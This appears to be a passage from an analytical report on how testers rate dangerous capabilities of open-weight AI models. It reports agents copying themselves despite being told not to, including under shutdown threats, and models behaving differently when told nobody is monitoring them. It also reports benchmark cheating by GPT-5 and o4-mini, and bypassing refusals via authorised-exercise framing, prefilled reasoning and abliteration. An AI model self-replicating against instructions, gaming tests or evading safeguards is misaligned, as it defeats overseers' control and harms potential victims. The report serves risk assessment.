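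Qwen2.5-72B had copied itself in nine out of ten attempts the year before. The Fudan group and UK AISI must have tested copying at different levels of difficulty, since this older, weaker model did well on Fudan's version while the best models of 2025 struggled with UK AISI's.

Open-weight models also have an advantage that a score averaged over all the parts would hide. An agent built on a closed model has to steal the weights from its developer before it can make an independent copy, while one built on GLM-5.3 can download them. The remaining obstacles for an open-weight model are getting suitable hardware and keeping it.

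### Green, yellow and red zones

The Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports tests for a wider range of dangers in 18 models, including DeepSeek-V3-0324, DeepSeek-R1-0528 and several versions of Qwen. Red lines mark outcomes the laboratory considers intolerable, and yellow lines are early warnings. For models below the yellow line, in the green zone, the laboratory recommends routine use with continued monitoring. It says developers should add protections and control how people use models in the yellow zone, and suspend development or deployment of models in the red zone.

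No model reached the red zone. The table gives the laboratory's overall placements, most of which cover groups of models without naming each one.

| Risk | What the tests measured | Placement |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber attack | Capture-the-flag exercises and simulated attacks | All green |
| Uncontrolled AI research | Whether a model behaves worse when told that nobody is monitoring it | All green |
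| Self-replication | Whether an agent copies itself to cope with too much work | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Deception | Lying under pressure and deliberately underperforming | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Persuasion | Changing the opinions of people and other models | Most yellow |
| Biology and chemistry | Hazardous knowledge, troubleshooting of laboratory work, and refusals | Yellow not ruled out for most |

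DeepSeek-R1-0528 had the highest score of any model on Cybench, which CAISI also used. It solved 25% of the 40 challenges, while o4-mini and two Claude models each solved 22.5%. The difference is one challenge, which is not evidence that R1-0528 was better. Still, an open-weight model could match some good closed models on this test in mid-2025 and remain in the green zone. The laboratory also tested agents against simulated networks with several machines and firewalls, and no model crossed the yellow line for cyber attack on either test.

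The tests behind the AI research line measure little of a model's ability to do research. In one, a model judged whether its own answers were safe, once after being told that its developers were watching and once after being told that they were not. The laboratory measured how much higher the percentage of answers the model called safe was in the first condition, and suggested a yellow line at a gap of 20 percentage points. DeepSeek-R1-0528 had no such gap, but it crossed the suggested line in the other test. The laboratory still placed every model in the green zone, apparently because it considered the self-judgment test more realistic.

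A green result on these tests is therefore no evidence that a model is below Anthropic's or OpenAI's threshold for AI research. The laboratory also concedes that current methods cannot define a red line for uncontrolled AI research, so the finding that no model crossed a red line means very little there.

### Copies in an overloaded cluster

In the laboratory's replication test, each agent ran as a service on a computer cluster, received more requests than it could handle, and had to restore normal service. The laboratory did not tell agents to replicate, but they had a manual for the cluster and could use the cluster's software to start more copies. The table shows results from ten runs with each model.

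| Model | Runs with at least one copy | Runs with more copies than needed | Total copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 100% | 10% | 20 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 50% | 10% | 11 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 66 |
| QwQ-32B | 100% | 100% | 43 |
| Qwen3-32B | 100% | 80% | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 0% | 20 |
| o4-mini | 90% | 60% | 32 |

A competent engineer would start more copies of an overloaded service, so the first column of results mostly measures competence. The excess copies are more relevant to danger, and the Qwen models made the most. But the cluster's software did the copying, which makes this task easier than Fudan's. For the closed models, the new "copy" was only another agent program calling the same model on its developer's servers, which is why the Fudan group had excluded closed models.

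Shanghai AI Lab combined these results into a safety score, which amounts to

S = 1 − R × (O + A) / 2

where R is the share of runs with a copy, O is the share with too many copies, and A is the total number of copies converted to a scale from 0 to 1. A model that copies itself every time but never makes too many has O = 0, so its score cannot fall below 0.5.

That is reasonable when copying is allowed, but in a second version of the test, the laboratory told agents not to use or interfere with the cluster's resources. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped copying itself, and o4-mini copied itself in only two runs, down from nine. Qwen3-32B, with its reasoning switched off, still copied itself in nine of ten runs, and Claude Sonnet 4 in all ten. The laboratory calls Claude Sonnet 4 conservative because it never made more copies than the task needed. But each of those copies broke the instruction, which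 seems a more serious sign of lost control than making too many copies when copying is allowed.

When the laboratory threatened to shut the agent down if it failed, o4-mini copied itself in three of ten runs, up from two without the threat. The laboratory took this as a sign that pressure made the model more likely to break the rule, but a difference of one run could easily be chance.

The laboratory's final ratings for self-replication are also inconsistent. In the summary, it puts most models in the green zone and certain reasoning models in yellow, but at the end of the detailed results, it puts agents in general in yellow. Reasoning doesn't obviously explain the difference in risk either, since Qwen2.5-72B, which made the most copies, is not a reasoning model.

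*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, February 2026) updated the work with newer models, including Kimi K2-0905, Qwen3-235B and GLM-4.7, but no DeepSeek model. It expanded the simulated cyber attacks to 32 environments and added a replication test in which agents faced repeated threats of termination. In capture-the-flag exercises, the models still consistently failed challenges that required long plans or complex reverse engineering (working out how a compiled program works).

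Their overview of the results no longer assigns green, yellow or red zones, so it does not place Kimi K2 in one. They also stopped testing on January 31, 2026, before the release of DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3. The green verdict on cyber attack therefore applies to models from the first half of 2025 and does not cover these four.

### An index and a lower line

Concordia AI, which later assessed DeepSeek V4 Pro, uses a numerical risk index to track models from 15 developers. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* reports the first results, for the third quarter of 2025. Over the previous year, the highest index for any model rose 31% in cyber attack and 50% in loss of control. DeepSeek's and Qwen's indices for cyber attack, biology and chemistry rose early and then fell, while those of the GPT and Claude families stayed low.

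GPT and Claude models were among the most capable available, so their low indices must reflect good behavior as well as ability. The index is therefore useful to a company choosing a model to deploy. It is less useful for judging what an attacker could do with downloaded weights. DeepSeek's index could have fallen because its newer models refuse more often, and an attacker can remove those refusals.

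By August 2026, risk indices had risen "severalfold as multiple models cross key threshold", according to a headline in Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China*. A model could cross a threshold on one of these indices by behaving worse, without becoming more capable, so that threshold need not match any company's danger threshold.

In November 2026, Concordia AI and Z.ai published *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which deliberately sets a lower bar for open-weight models. It keeps the three zones but applies them to the release of weights. A developer can publish a green-zone model in full, should restrict or stage the release of a yellow-zone model, and should suspend the release of a red-zone model. To stay in the green zone, a model has to be acceptably safe even after someone has removed its safeguards or fine-tuned it for harm.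 Tse, Galeev and colleagues leave out loss of control, which would include self-replication, because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse.

Tse and colleagues argue that an open-weight model should count as having crossed a threshold at a lower level of ability than a closed one, because its developer cannot control who uses or alters it. This is a sensible precaution, since nobody can reverse the release of a model's weights. But the lower threshold applies to the model's ability as released. If testers have already fine-tuned the model to find the worst it can do, they have accounted for part of the difference between open and closed models, and lowering the threshold by the full amount would count that part twice.

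They also let the line depend on how well society can withstand the harm, so a model that is over the line could fall below it once defenses improve.

Under this approach, GLM-5.3 could have crossed a line that an equally capable closed model has not reached. A verdict of "crossed" can result from a lower line as well as from a stronger model. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, crossed Fudan's line in 2024 because the line was set at copying itself inside a prepared machine, which may have been easier than most five-minute tasks.

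## How hard the testers tried to bring out each model's abilities

When UK AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, it made no special effort to improve their performance. Most tests of open-weight models have the same limitation. The testers used each model as its developer released it, with a fairly simple scaffold and a fixed budget. OpenAI went much further with gpt-oss and trained a copy to do dangerous tasks as well as possible before deciding whether to release the model.

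The table compares how four testers set up their main tests.

| Tester and model | Scaffold | Budget | Refusal training | Extra training | Host |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, DeepSeek-V3 | A complex one, after a simpler one did badly | 2 million tokens and 10 hours per run | Left in place | None | Another company |
| CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 | The same simple one for every model | 0.5 or 1 million weighted tokens on most agent tasks | Left in place | None | CAISI's own cloud servers |
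| UK AISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 | Not tuned to the model | 2.5 million tokens on short tasks, 100 million on ranges | Left in place | None | Other companies |
| OpenAI, gpt-oss | Several, with a command line and a browser | Usually 12 attempts at each cyber task | Removed | In biology and cyber | OpenAI |

### Scaffolds, budgets and attempts

METR's basic scaffold worked well for most leading models but badly for DeepSeek-V3, so METR switched to one called Triframe. At each step, the model writes a plan, proposes three commands that follow it and three that ignore it, and rates all six twice. The scaffold then runs the command with the highest average rating. Triframe significantly improved V3's performance. If METR had kept the basic scaffold, it would have underestimated V3's abilities because the model and the software were poorly matched.

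METR still spent less time on V3 than on other models. In its summary, METR speculates that much more elicitation would not significantly change the results. This is hard to reconcile with its suspicion that basic training in agent work would help, and with the large difference that changing the scaffold had already made.

Token budgets can also limit a model's performance. CAISI capped each attempt at 1 million weighted tokens on CTF-Archive-Diamond and PortBench, and at half that on SWE-Bench Verified. Each token the model writes counts in full. Each token it reads counts as 0.23 the first time, plus 0.02 every time it reads it. Those repeated readings add up because an agent rereads its history at every step. An agent that reads 100,000 tokens at each of 300 steps reads 30 million in total. At 0.02 each, they use up 600,000 of its 1 million weighted tokens, not counting any it writes.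 A cap like this can cut off the long runs that a determined attacker would pay for.

A model's score also depends on how the tester counts attempts. UK AISI averages over five attempts at each short task, so a model that solved every task in exactly one of the five would score 20%, even though an attacker who made the same five attempts would have solved them all.

### Hosts and refusals

Two companies can get different results from the same open-weight model if one has compressed the weights or configured the model badly. CAISI avoided this problem by running the models itself. It used a version of GLM-5.2 that stores each weight in 8 bits instead of 16, because Z.ai seems to serve that version to its customers. CAISI checked its setup by reproducing Z.ai's scores on GPQA-Diamond and a mathematics test.

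Those tests consist of short questions, so they could miss a fault that affects only long tasks, such as a scaffold that does not pass the model's earlier reasoning back to it. Japan's AI Safety Institute had to change that setting, among others, before GLM-5.3 performed properly on ExploitBench.

Testers have less control over a model when another company runs it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that A Security, an Israeli company, had to run DeepSeek V4.1 Flash through a single provider route because earlier runs through another provider had "heavy fallback". METR ran DeepSeek-V3 on another company's servers and told it to write commands as blocks of text instead of using DeepSeek's own tool-calling format, which METR thinks might have worked better.

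Hosting can also rule out some tests, as it did when UK AISI / CAISI assessed Kimi K3. The assessment therefore leaves open whether Kimi K3 is better or worse at the kinds of hacking that the institutes could not test.

Refusals made little difference to the cyber results. CAISI left every model's refusal training in place, but GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks that CAISI checked for refusals. DeepSeek V4 Pro sometimes refused UK AISI's tasks, mostly in reverse engineering, but complied after a few more attempts. But in biology, refusals can hide almost all of a model's knowledge, as OpenAI found with gpt-oss.

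### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tested gpt-oss before releasing it in August 2025. Developers of earlier open-weight models had estimated the potential for harm by reporting how often the released model refused unsafe requests. OpenAI's researchers objected that an attacker could alter a released model, so they wanted to know how dangerous gpt-oss could become if someone did.

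OpenAI's researchers imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training software and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, but without the means to build a similar model from scratch. Playing that role, they trained gpt-oss to stop refusing requests, then trained separate versions to be as capable as possible in biology and in cyber attack. They did not release these versions. They did not train a version for AI research, because gpt-oss was not close to the High threshold in that area and they doubted that a little more training would change that.

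The main biology results came from four tests.

| Test | What the model has to do | Expert score | gpt-oss after the extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions | Answer open questions about biological threats | 20% | Above the experts |
| Tacit knowledge | Answer multiple-choice questions about practical know-how | 63% (80th percentile), 80% (consensus) | Between the two |
| ProtocolQA | Find errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% | Below the experts |
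| TroubleshootingBench | Find errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% (80th percentile) | Below the experts |

The released gpt-oss model scored zero on the long-form questions because it refused to answer them. After further training, it outscored the experts. A tester who had left the refusals in place would have concluded that the model had no ability in the subject.

OpenAI mainly compared the altered gpt-oss with its closed model o3, which it had already judged to be below High. The altered model scored one point higher than o3 on tacit knowledge and lower on the other three tests. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, helped run four more tests, on which the altered model did about as well as o3 on average. It also scored three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser.

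The researchers also compared gpt-oss with R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking on OpenAI's own four tests. The altered model was generally the best in biology, but it clearly beat all three only on TroubleshootingBench. On most tests, at least one of the others came close to gpt-oss even before the extra training. OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add little to what people could already do with open-weight models.

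OpenAI did not give the other three models extra training, so it probably underestimated their abilities. That supports its case for releasing gpt-oss, because the rivals' real abilities were probably closer to those of the altered model than the scores suggest. But it also means the study cannot show that those rivals were below High. If the same training had improved Kimi K2 as much as it improved gpt-oss, Kimi K2 might have outscored it.

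Another comparison casts doubt on making open-weight models safer by removing biology material from their training data. OpenAI had roughly halved the material from several biology datasets in gpt-oss's initial training, but had made no such reduction for o4-mini, a closed model with similar general ability. When neither model refused, they did about equally well in biology. Halving the data therefore seems to have had little effect, though removing much more of it might work better.

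### Why the cyber training added so little

The extra training barely improved the model's ability to carry out cyber attacks. On professional-level capture-the-flag exercises, the altered model improved by an amount within the margin of error and still scored three points below o3. OpenAI also tested models on five small simulated networks, four of them easy. No model completed any of them without hints, although each was designed to be solvable.

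Removing gpt-oss's refusals did not improve its results on the cyber tasks, because the original model had never refused them. A browser did not help much either. The model did not try to use it in 74% of attempts, and browsing turned up something useful only 4% of the time. The model failed mostly because it managed its time badly, misused its tools and gave up on promising approaches too early, rather than because of problems specific to hacking. Other methods, including a scaffold in which the model chose the best of several possible next steps, added no more than four percentage points.

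The failures on the simulated networks are the best evidence that gpt-oss was below the High threshold in cybersecurity. A model that cannot get through an easy network with a planted attack route is very unlikely to automate an attack on a reasonably hardened one. The exercises are weaker evidence, because the training data was small and contained no examples of real zero-day exploits. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that dividing the work among several agents might have produced better results.

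According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the altered versions did not reach the High threshold in biology or cyber. Wallace and colleagues describe the added risk as small but their results as noisy. They warn that many small increases could together still bring open-weight models to High or Critical.

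### What the reviewers objected to

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its method. OpenAI says it did not ask them to repeat the experiment because the training required so many resources. The reviewers made 22 recommendations and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they marked urgent. Among other changes, it added TroubleshootingBench, whose material is not available online, and reported refusals separately from other failures.

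OpenAI gave reasons for declining the other three urgent recommendations:

- Reviewers wanted it to use the best of several attempts in all its tests. OpenAI had done some experiments of this kind and expected little more from the rest.
- They wanted it to drop ProtocolQA from its criteria because the test covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI replied that the test measured something its others did not.
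- They wanted it to count how often closed models refuse, and to estimate how much an attacker could gain by using an open-weight model for the requests they refuse. OpenAI said closed models rarely refuse the harmless questions it uses as substitutes for dangerous ones, so the comparison would show little.

The third reply is the least convincing. If closed models answer the harmless substitutes but refuse the real requests, the substitutes cannot show how much an open-weight model would help with the real ones.

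METR (2025) made 17 of the recommendations, six of them urgent. It was satisfied with OpenAI's response to all the urgent ones except a request for clear criteria for rating a model High. OpenAI first replied that it makes a holistic judgment. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but it did not share them or explain how it had chosen them.

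The missing criteria matter because o3 was close to High in biology. It had beaten OpenAI's expert baselines on three of four biology tests, all but ProtocolQA. A model slightly weaker than o3 could therefore be only just below the threshold, and its rating could depend heavily on one test. OpenAI later found that o3 also fell short of the experts on TroubleshootingBench, which makes the rating more secure, but outsiders still cannot tell what score would have changed it.

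The review was also narrow. OpenAI accepted only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days, using data it could obtain. It did not ask METR whether releasing gpt-oss was a good idea, or what might happen if a better-funded company retrained the model and published the result. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to differences between a draft of the study and the published version, but says its conclusions did not change.

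Even so, outsiders can learn more about the rating from METR's published objections than they usually learn about a company's internal decisions. The objections support OpenAI's claim that it tried hard to bring out gpt-oss's abilities, but they give much less support to its claim that the result was below High, because METR never saw where OpenAI had set the threshold for High.

### Scores that are too high

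Tests can also make a model look better than it is. In late 2025, CAISI used an AI tool to search its old logs for cheating, and people checked the successful cases. On Cybench, GPT-5 had in three cases solved challenges by finding published answers online, and o3 had done so in one. Agents had also found an answer that CAISI had accidentally left in a configuration file. On CVE-Bench, GPT-4o was supposed to exploit a particular flaw to trap a server in an endless loop. Instead, it flooded the server with random data until the server stopped responding, and the grading software counted this as a success.

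Successful cheating was rare on most benchmarks. On SWE-Bench Verified, o4-mini passed 5 of 498 tasks by satisfying the automated tests without fixing the problem, which added one percentage point to its score. Unsuccessful attempts were much more common. Every model CAISI checked tried to guess a Cybench answer at least once, and none succeeded.

CAISI found no successful cheating by DeepSeek's models on Cybench or SWE-Bench Verified. Cheating therefore slightly inflated the American closed models' scores in CAISI's 2025 comparisons on these two tests, which made the open-weight models look slightly further behind.

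Correcting for what a model remembers is harder than correcting for cheating. Help Net Security reports that remembered code helped GLM-5.3 in most of the successful searches for planted flaws that Irregular examined. A test with a planted attack path, such as The Last Ones, can also make a model look more capable than it is.

### What attackers can add after release

Underestimating a model's abilities does more damage when the model is open-weight. If a closed model turns out to be more dangerous with a better scaffold than its developer thought, the developer can restrict access or add monitoring, but nobody can do that for downloaded copies of an open-weight model. Testers usually have days or weeks, while attackers can work on the same weights for years and use new scaffolds as they appear.

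The simplest thing an attacker can add is more attempts. Wallace and colleagues estimated how far this could take gpt-oss on professional-level capture-the-flag exercises, using a curve that can be written as

P = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

where P is the share of exercises the model solves at least once in k attempts, p is its success rate on one attempt, and α measures how much the repeats help. If α is 1, the attempts are independent. If it is lower, the model tends to fail again where it has failed before. They estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts to reach 75%.

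Suppose the model succeeds on 20% of single attempts. To reach 75%, k^α must equal ln 0.25 / ln 0.8, or about 6.2. With 367 attempts, that makes α about 0.31, so the 367 attempts raise the success rate only as much as about six independent ones would. On the same assumptions, the model would solve 38% of the exercises in 12 attempts, the number OpenAI allowed in its main results, and 60% in 100. Going from 12 attempts to 367, about 30 times as many, would roughly double the score.

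An attacker can make that many attempts only where failures go unnoticed, such as on a private copy of the software. Cost may not be a serious obstacle. UK AISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28 per task on short tasks it always solved. At that price, 367 attempts would cost about $103, though harder tasks would cost more.

Better scaffolds may help open-weight models catch up with closed ones. In November 2026, A Security tested seven models in its own four-agent system for finding and exploiting flaws in web applications. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the planted flaws in every run. GLM-5.3 found 86% per run and was the only model to find every flaw at least once in three runs. The five closed models, from Google, xAI and OpenAI, did no better than GLM-5.3 per run. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the best of them, Gemini 3.8 Flash, also found 86%.

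This looks very different from CAISI's results, in which open-weight models trail by months. But each of A Security's test sites had only 14 flaws, so a model that scored 93% found 13 and one that scored 86% found 12. When several models find nearly every flaw, the test can't show which is best. The results do show that someone with suitable software can get very good results from an open-weight model on this kind of task, but it is unclear how much the four-agent system helped, because the company did not also run the same models in a simple scaffold.

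Further training may improve a model's performance more than extra attempts or scaffolds do. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 only weeks before Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which was built on the same base model and was much better at hacking. CAISI's scores were accurate enough for GLM-5.2 but greatly understated what the base model could do with more training.

OpenAI's cyber training had added almost nothing to gpt-oss a year earlier. Poor general skills as an agent had held gpt-oss back, and OpenAI trained it on a few hundred hacking puzzles. Z.ai says in *GLM-5.3* that its model also became much better at complex coding and long tasks, which may explain the different result. Z.ai has expertise and computing power that most attackers lack, so its success does not show that a criminal group could have done the same. A government or well-funded company might have been able to, starting from the weights of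 GLM-5.2.

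## What removable refusals do to a risk rating

OpenAI and Google rate a model's capability as if it had no safeguards. Each company then judges how well its safeguards would prevent misuse and whether the remaining risk is low enough to release the model. In its tests of closed models, CAISI likewise switched off the outer safeguards to measure capability and left them on to measure how often the models helped with harmful requests.

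Refusals therefore do not affect whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. A model with High cyberattack capability still counts as High even if it refuses every harmful request. Refusals can only reduce the risk that remains, and they reduce it much less for an open-weight model than for a closed one.

### The same capability with and without controls

GPT-5.3-Codex and GLM-5.2 did about equally well on UK AISI's short hacking tasks, and OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cyber. Similar scores on one set of tasks do not prove that GLM-5.2 belongs at the same level, but suppose it does.

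A criminal who wants to attack a company with GPT-5.3-Codex has to send every request through OpenAI. The model may refuse, a classifier may block the request, or OpenAI may notice the activity and ban the account. A long attack gives OpenAI many chances to stop it. If an attack takes 100 requests and OpenAI has a 5% chance of detecting each one, the chance that it detects none is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. Real monitoring would do worse, because a disguise that works for one request will probably work for the next. But OpenAI can also improve its monitoring when it learns of a failure.

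If the criminal runs GLM-5.2 on a private server, the only obstacle is the model's refusals, which the criminal can train out. Z.ai cannot see the requests, ban the user or withdraw the model. Both models are rated High in this example, but OpenAI could argue that its safeguards make the remaining risk of GPT-5.3-Codex acceptable, while almost all of the risk from GLM-5.2 would remain.

### How well refusals have held up

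Open-weight models differ widely in how well they resist jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's refusals. According to NIST, DeepSeek's R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests when CAISI used a common jailbreak in 2025, compared with 8% for the American models.

GLM-5.2 refused most malicious cyber requests, even with a jailbreak, and jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But it never refused to develop an exploit when working as an agent. CAISI suggests that the model's safeguards do not fully prevent it from helping with hacking when nothing in the request is openly malicious. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested, but much more often than the American ones.

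This is a serious weakness in cyber because a criminal and a security tester can need the same exploit, and the criminal can often leave the malicious purpose out of the request. UK AISI likewise found its tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro "largely unimpeded by safeguards".

Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, depending on the technique. Kumari reports that the model refused a direct malicious request but complied 64% of the time when the researchers presented the request as an authorized security exercise. The rate rose to 92% when they wrote the start of the model's reasoning for it, and to 100% for a copy they had altered by abliteration, which changes a model's weights to weaken its tendency to refuse. The Japanese technology site ITmedia cautions that these figures come from different conditions, so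 the 100% result does not mean that every attempt to get past the released model's safeguards succeeds.

The same attacks did not succeed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic was testing its own product against a competitor's, but CAISI had found a similar contrast between American models and DeepSeek's a year earlier. Outsiders cannot try abliteration on Claude because they do not have its weights.

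Altering GLM-5.3 to remove most of its refusals took about 2,200 hours of processor time and cost about $4,400, ITmedia reports. Before the change, the model refused more than 90% of the harmful requests in standard tests. Afterwards it refused about 3% on JailbreakBench, 2% on HarmBench and 12% on StrongREJECT. Tom's Hardware gives a single figure of 6%, which is about the average of the three, and 14% for the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash. The altered GLM-5.3 did as well as the original on science tests and scored only a few percent lower on some of the cyber tests.

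### The argument for rating capability alone

These results support an argument that raters should ignore an open-weight model's safeguards altogether:

1. A risk rating should reflect what people who intend harm can do with the model.
2. Those people can use any version of an open-weight model, including copies that someone else has altered.
3. Removing the refusals is cheap and takes away little of the model's ability.
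4. Classifiers, monitoring and bans do not work on private copies.
5. No safeguard is therefore left that would justify a rating lower than the model's capability implies.

Whether the opening premise holds depends on what the rating is for. A company choosing a model for customer service has good reason to care how often the unaltered version refuses, and by that measure GLM-5.2 would be a better choice than R1-0528. The difference matters much less to a criminal who can alter either model. CAISI similarly calls its own safeguard results a "lower bound" on how easily people could misuse the models, because its tests used only prompts.

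OpenAI, like Anthropic, has provided evidence that refusals are cheap to remove. It trained them out of gpt-oss before releasing the model, and it had good reason to hope that the model would resist. An attacker may not have to pay the $4,400, since Kumari reports that other developers published modified copies of GLM-5.3 within days of its release.

Z.ai accepted much of this argument in the release framework it published with Concordia AI. However, the argument depends on two debatable assumptions: that refusals are the only protection a developer can build into the weights, and that attackers will run their own copies.

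### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A developer can try to keep a model from learning dangerous material by filtering its training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this with biology in *Deep Ignorance*. They flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list that included words such as "pathogen". Their strictest filter removed every flagged document, about 8% of the initial training data. A milder version sent some of the flagged documents to a small classifier, which allowed harmless ones back in. They then trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with and without the filters.

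The filtered models did no better than chance on one set of questions about threat-related biology, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. To test whether an attacker could restore the knowledge, they fine-tuned the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text for about 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models protected by methods applied after initial training. OpenAI had seen little benefit from halving the biology material in gpt-oss's training data, so how much a developer removes may matter a lot.

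The computing cost of these attacks was very small. A run took about 17 hours on two processors, or 34 processor hours, which would cost about $70 at the $2 per processor hour implied by Anthropic's figures for GLM-5.3. O'Brien and colleagues accept that a few thousand more steps would cost an attacker very little. They expect suitable training data to be the main obstacle. The harmless biology dataset they used, together with its related datasets and tests, cost more than $200,000 to make, and dangerous data might be harder to get.

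This obstacle is much smaller in cyber. Descriptions of flaws, fixes and working exploits are often public, and a program can check automatically whether an exploit works. A model can therefore improve by practicing, without a team of experts to write its training material. Axios reported that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 by letting it practice cyber tasks in controlled environments. There is no equally easy way to check whether a biological procedure works.

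Filtered models could also use dangerous information when the researchers gave it to them. That weakness is worse in a hacking agent, which can read the target's code, look up a flaw and test its ideas. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with a search tool could find the same information without a model. That is a fair reply for a model that only answers questions, but an agent can also act on the information.

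The hardest part is deciding what to remove. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as producing toxic text. Exploit writing fits neither description well. It requires some specialized knowledge, but it also depends on reading code, finding errors and understanding how programs use memory, which a model learns from ordinary programming material. Removing enough of that material to prevent hacking would probably ruin the model as a programming tool, which is what most of its customers want.

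*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes a later attempt at more precise filtering, which removes parts of documents instead of whole ones. It acknowledges that filtering is hard to get right for information with both good and bad uses, but recommends it as safer than existing safeguards added after initial training. It also suggests that a developer could train the missing material back in at a reasonable cost. The developer might then publish the filtered model and offer a more knowledgeable version to trusted users. This could work well for virology, but it is less clear what the published version would leave out for cyber.

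The most promising thing to leave out of training is deliberate practice on cyber exercises. GLM-5.3's improvement over GLM-5.2 came from post-training, so the model might have been much less dangerous if Z.ai had left those exercises out. But its general coding improved too, and Z.ai has not shown how much of the hacking skill came from the exercises and how much from coding training. A government or well-funded company could also add the exercises later.

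A rating based on capability alone can account for filtering. If filtering works, the model is less capable and should get a lower rating for that reason. The tester only has to check that the ability stays low after a serious attempt to train it back in.

### Making a model harder to retrain

Tamper-resistant training aims to make a model harder to alter. One method that O'Brien and colleagues tested, circuit breaking, disrupts a model's internal processing when it deals with a forbidden subject. It blocked some attacks that filtering did not, including attempts to supply the dangerous information in the prompt. But fine-tuning on Wikipedia text unrelated to the forbidden biology quickly undid it. A company fine-tuning the model on its own documents might remove the protection by accident.

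Combining circuit breaking with filtering gave the best protection overall, but no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and gave it a passage containing the answer.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, started earlier, during the model's initial training. They filtered out medical text and also used gradient ascent. Normal training adjusts the weights to make the next piece of text easier to predict, while gradient ascent adjusts them to make it harder. Glarou and Jaggi alternated between the two, so the model became worse at predicting medical text while it continued to learn everything else. An attacker then needed over 20 times as much medical text as with filtering alone to bring the model up to the level of an unfiltered one.

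This is a large gain, but the model had only 1 billion parameters, and GLM-5.3 has 320 billion. Medical writing is also easier to separate from other text than hacking is from programming. If a developer used gradient ascent to make a model bad at predicting exploit code, the model might also become bad at predicting similar code that programmers need.

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) treats it as an open question whether the results for language models carry over to models trained on biological data. It cites an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned one such model, Evo 2, on virus genomes that its developers had excluded from its training data, and improved some of its potentially dangerous abilities.

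Making refusals more expensive to remove does less good when attackers can share the modified model. If Z.ai had made GLM-5.3's refusals 20 times as expensive to remove, removing them would have cost $88,000 instead of $4,400. Many criminals could not or would not pay that, but only one person would have to. Tamper resistance would be worth much more if removing refusals cost nearly as much as training a new model, but no published result comes near that for cyber.

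### Controls on hosted copies

Many people who use open-weight models do not run them privately. Tom's Hardware notes that an altered GLM-5.3 needs enormous computing power to run at a workable speed. At one byte per parameter, its weights alone take up 320 gigabytes. Someone without that hardware has to go through Z.ai or another hosting company, which can screen requests and ban users.

Before Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, it limited the most sensitive cyber functions to selected partners and verified users, KrASIA reports. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary arrangement with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organizations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting security flaws. Once Z.ai published the weights, it could enforce its restrictions only on its own service.

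Controls applied by hosting companies may help more in cyber than in biology. Someone asking a dangerous biology question may need only a few thousand tokens and can wait for a slow computer to produce them. An agent attacking a network can use tens of millions of tokens, so a criminal needs much better hardware to run it privately at a useful speed. If the criminal uses a hosting company instead, the company receives a long series of requests, which gives it more chances to notice the attack.

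Attackers can still choose the host with the weakest controls, rent processors and install the model themselves, or run it on cloud systems they have broken into. A smaller model such as GLM-5.3-Flash needs less hardware, and it has already helped researchers build an exploit from known flaws. Much of what an attacker asks for looks like legitimate security work, which is a problem for hosts that monitor requests as well as for refusal training.

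Hosting can create a further risk if the model has access to the host's computers. Mindgard, a company that sells AI security testing, warned that hackers could use a jailbroken Kimi K2.6, a Moonshot AI model, to run code on computing resources connected to it and possibly launch attacks from there, according to Mint. Mindgard also got K2.6 and another Moonshot model, K3 Swarm, to discuss biological weapons and assassinations, but did not establish whether the information they gave would work.

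Z.ai can reasonably claim a lower risk rating for a well-monitored service than for the weights it publishes. GLM-5.3 would then need two ratings, and only the service's rating could take Z.ai's monitoring and bans into account.

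## Inferring a crossing from parity with a closed model

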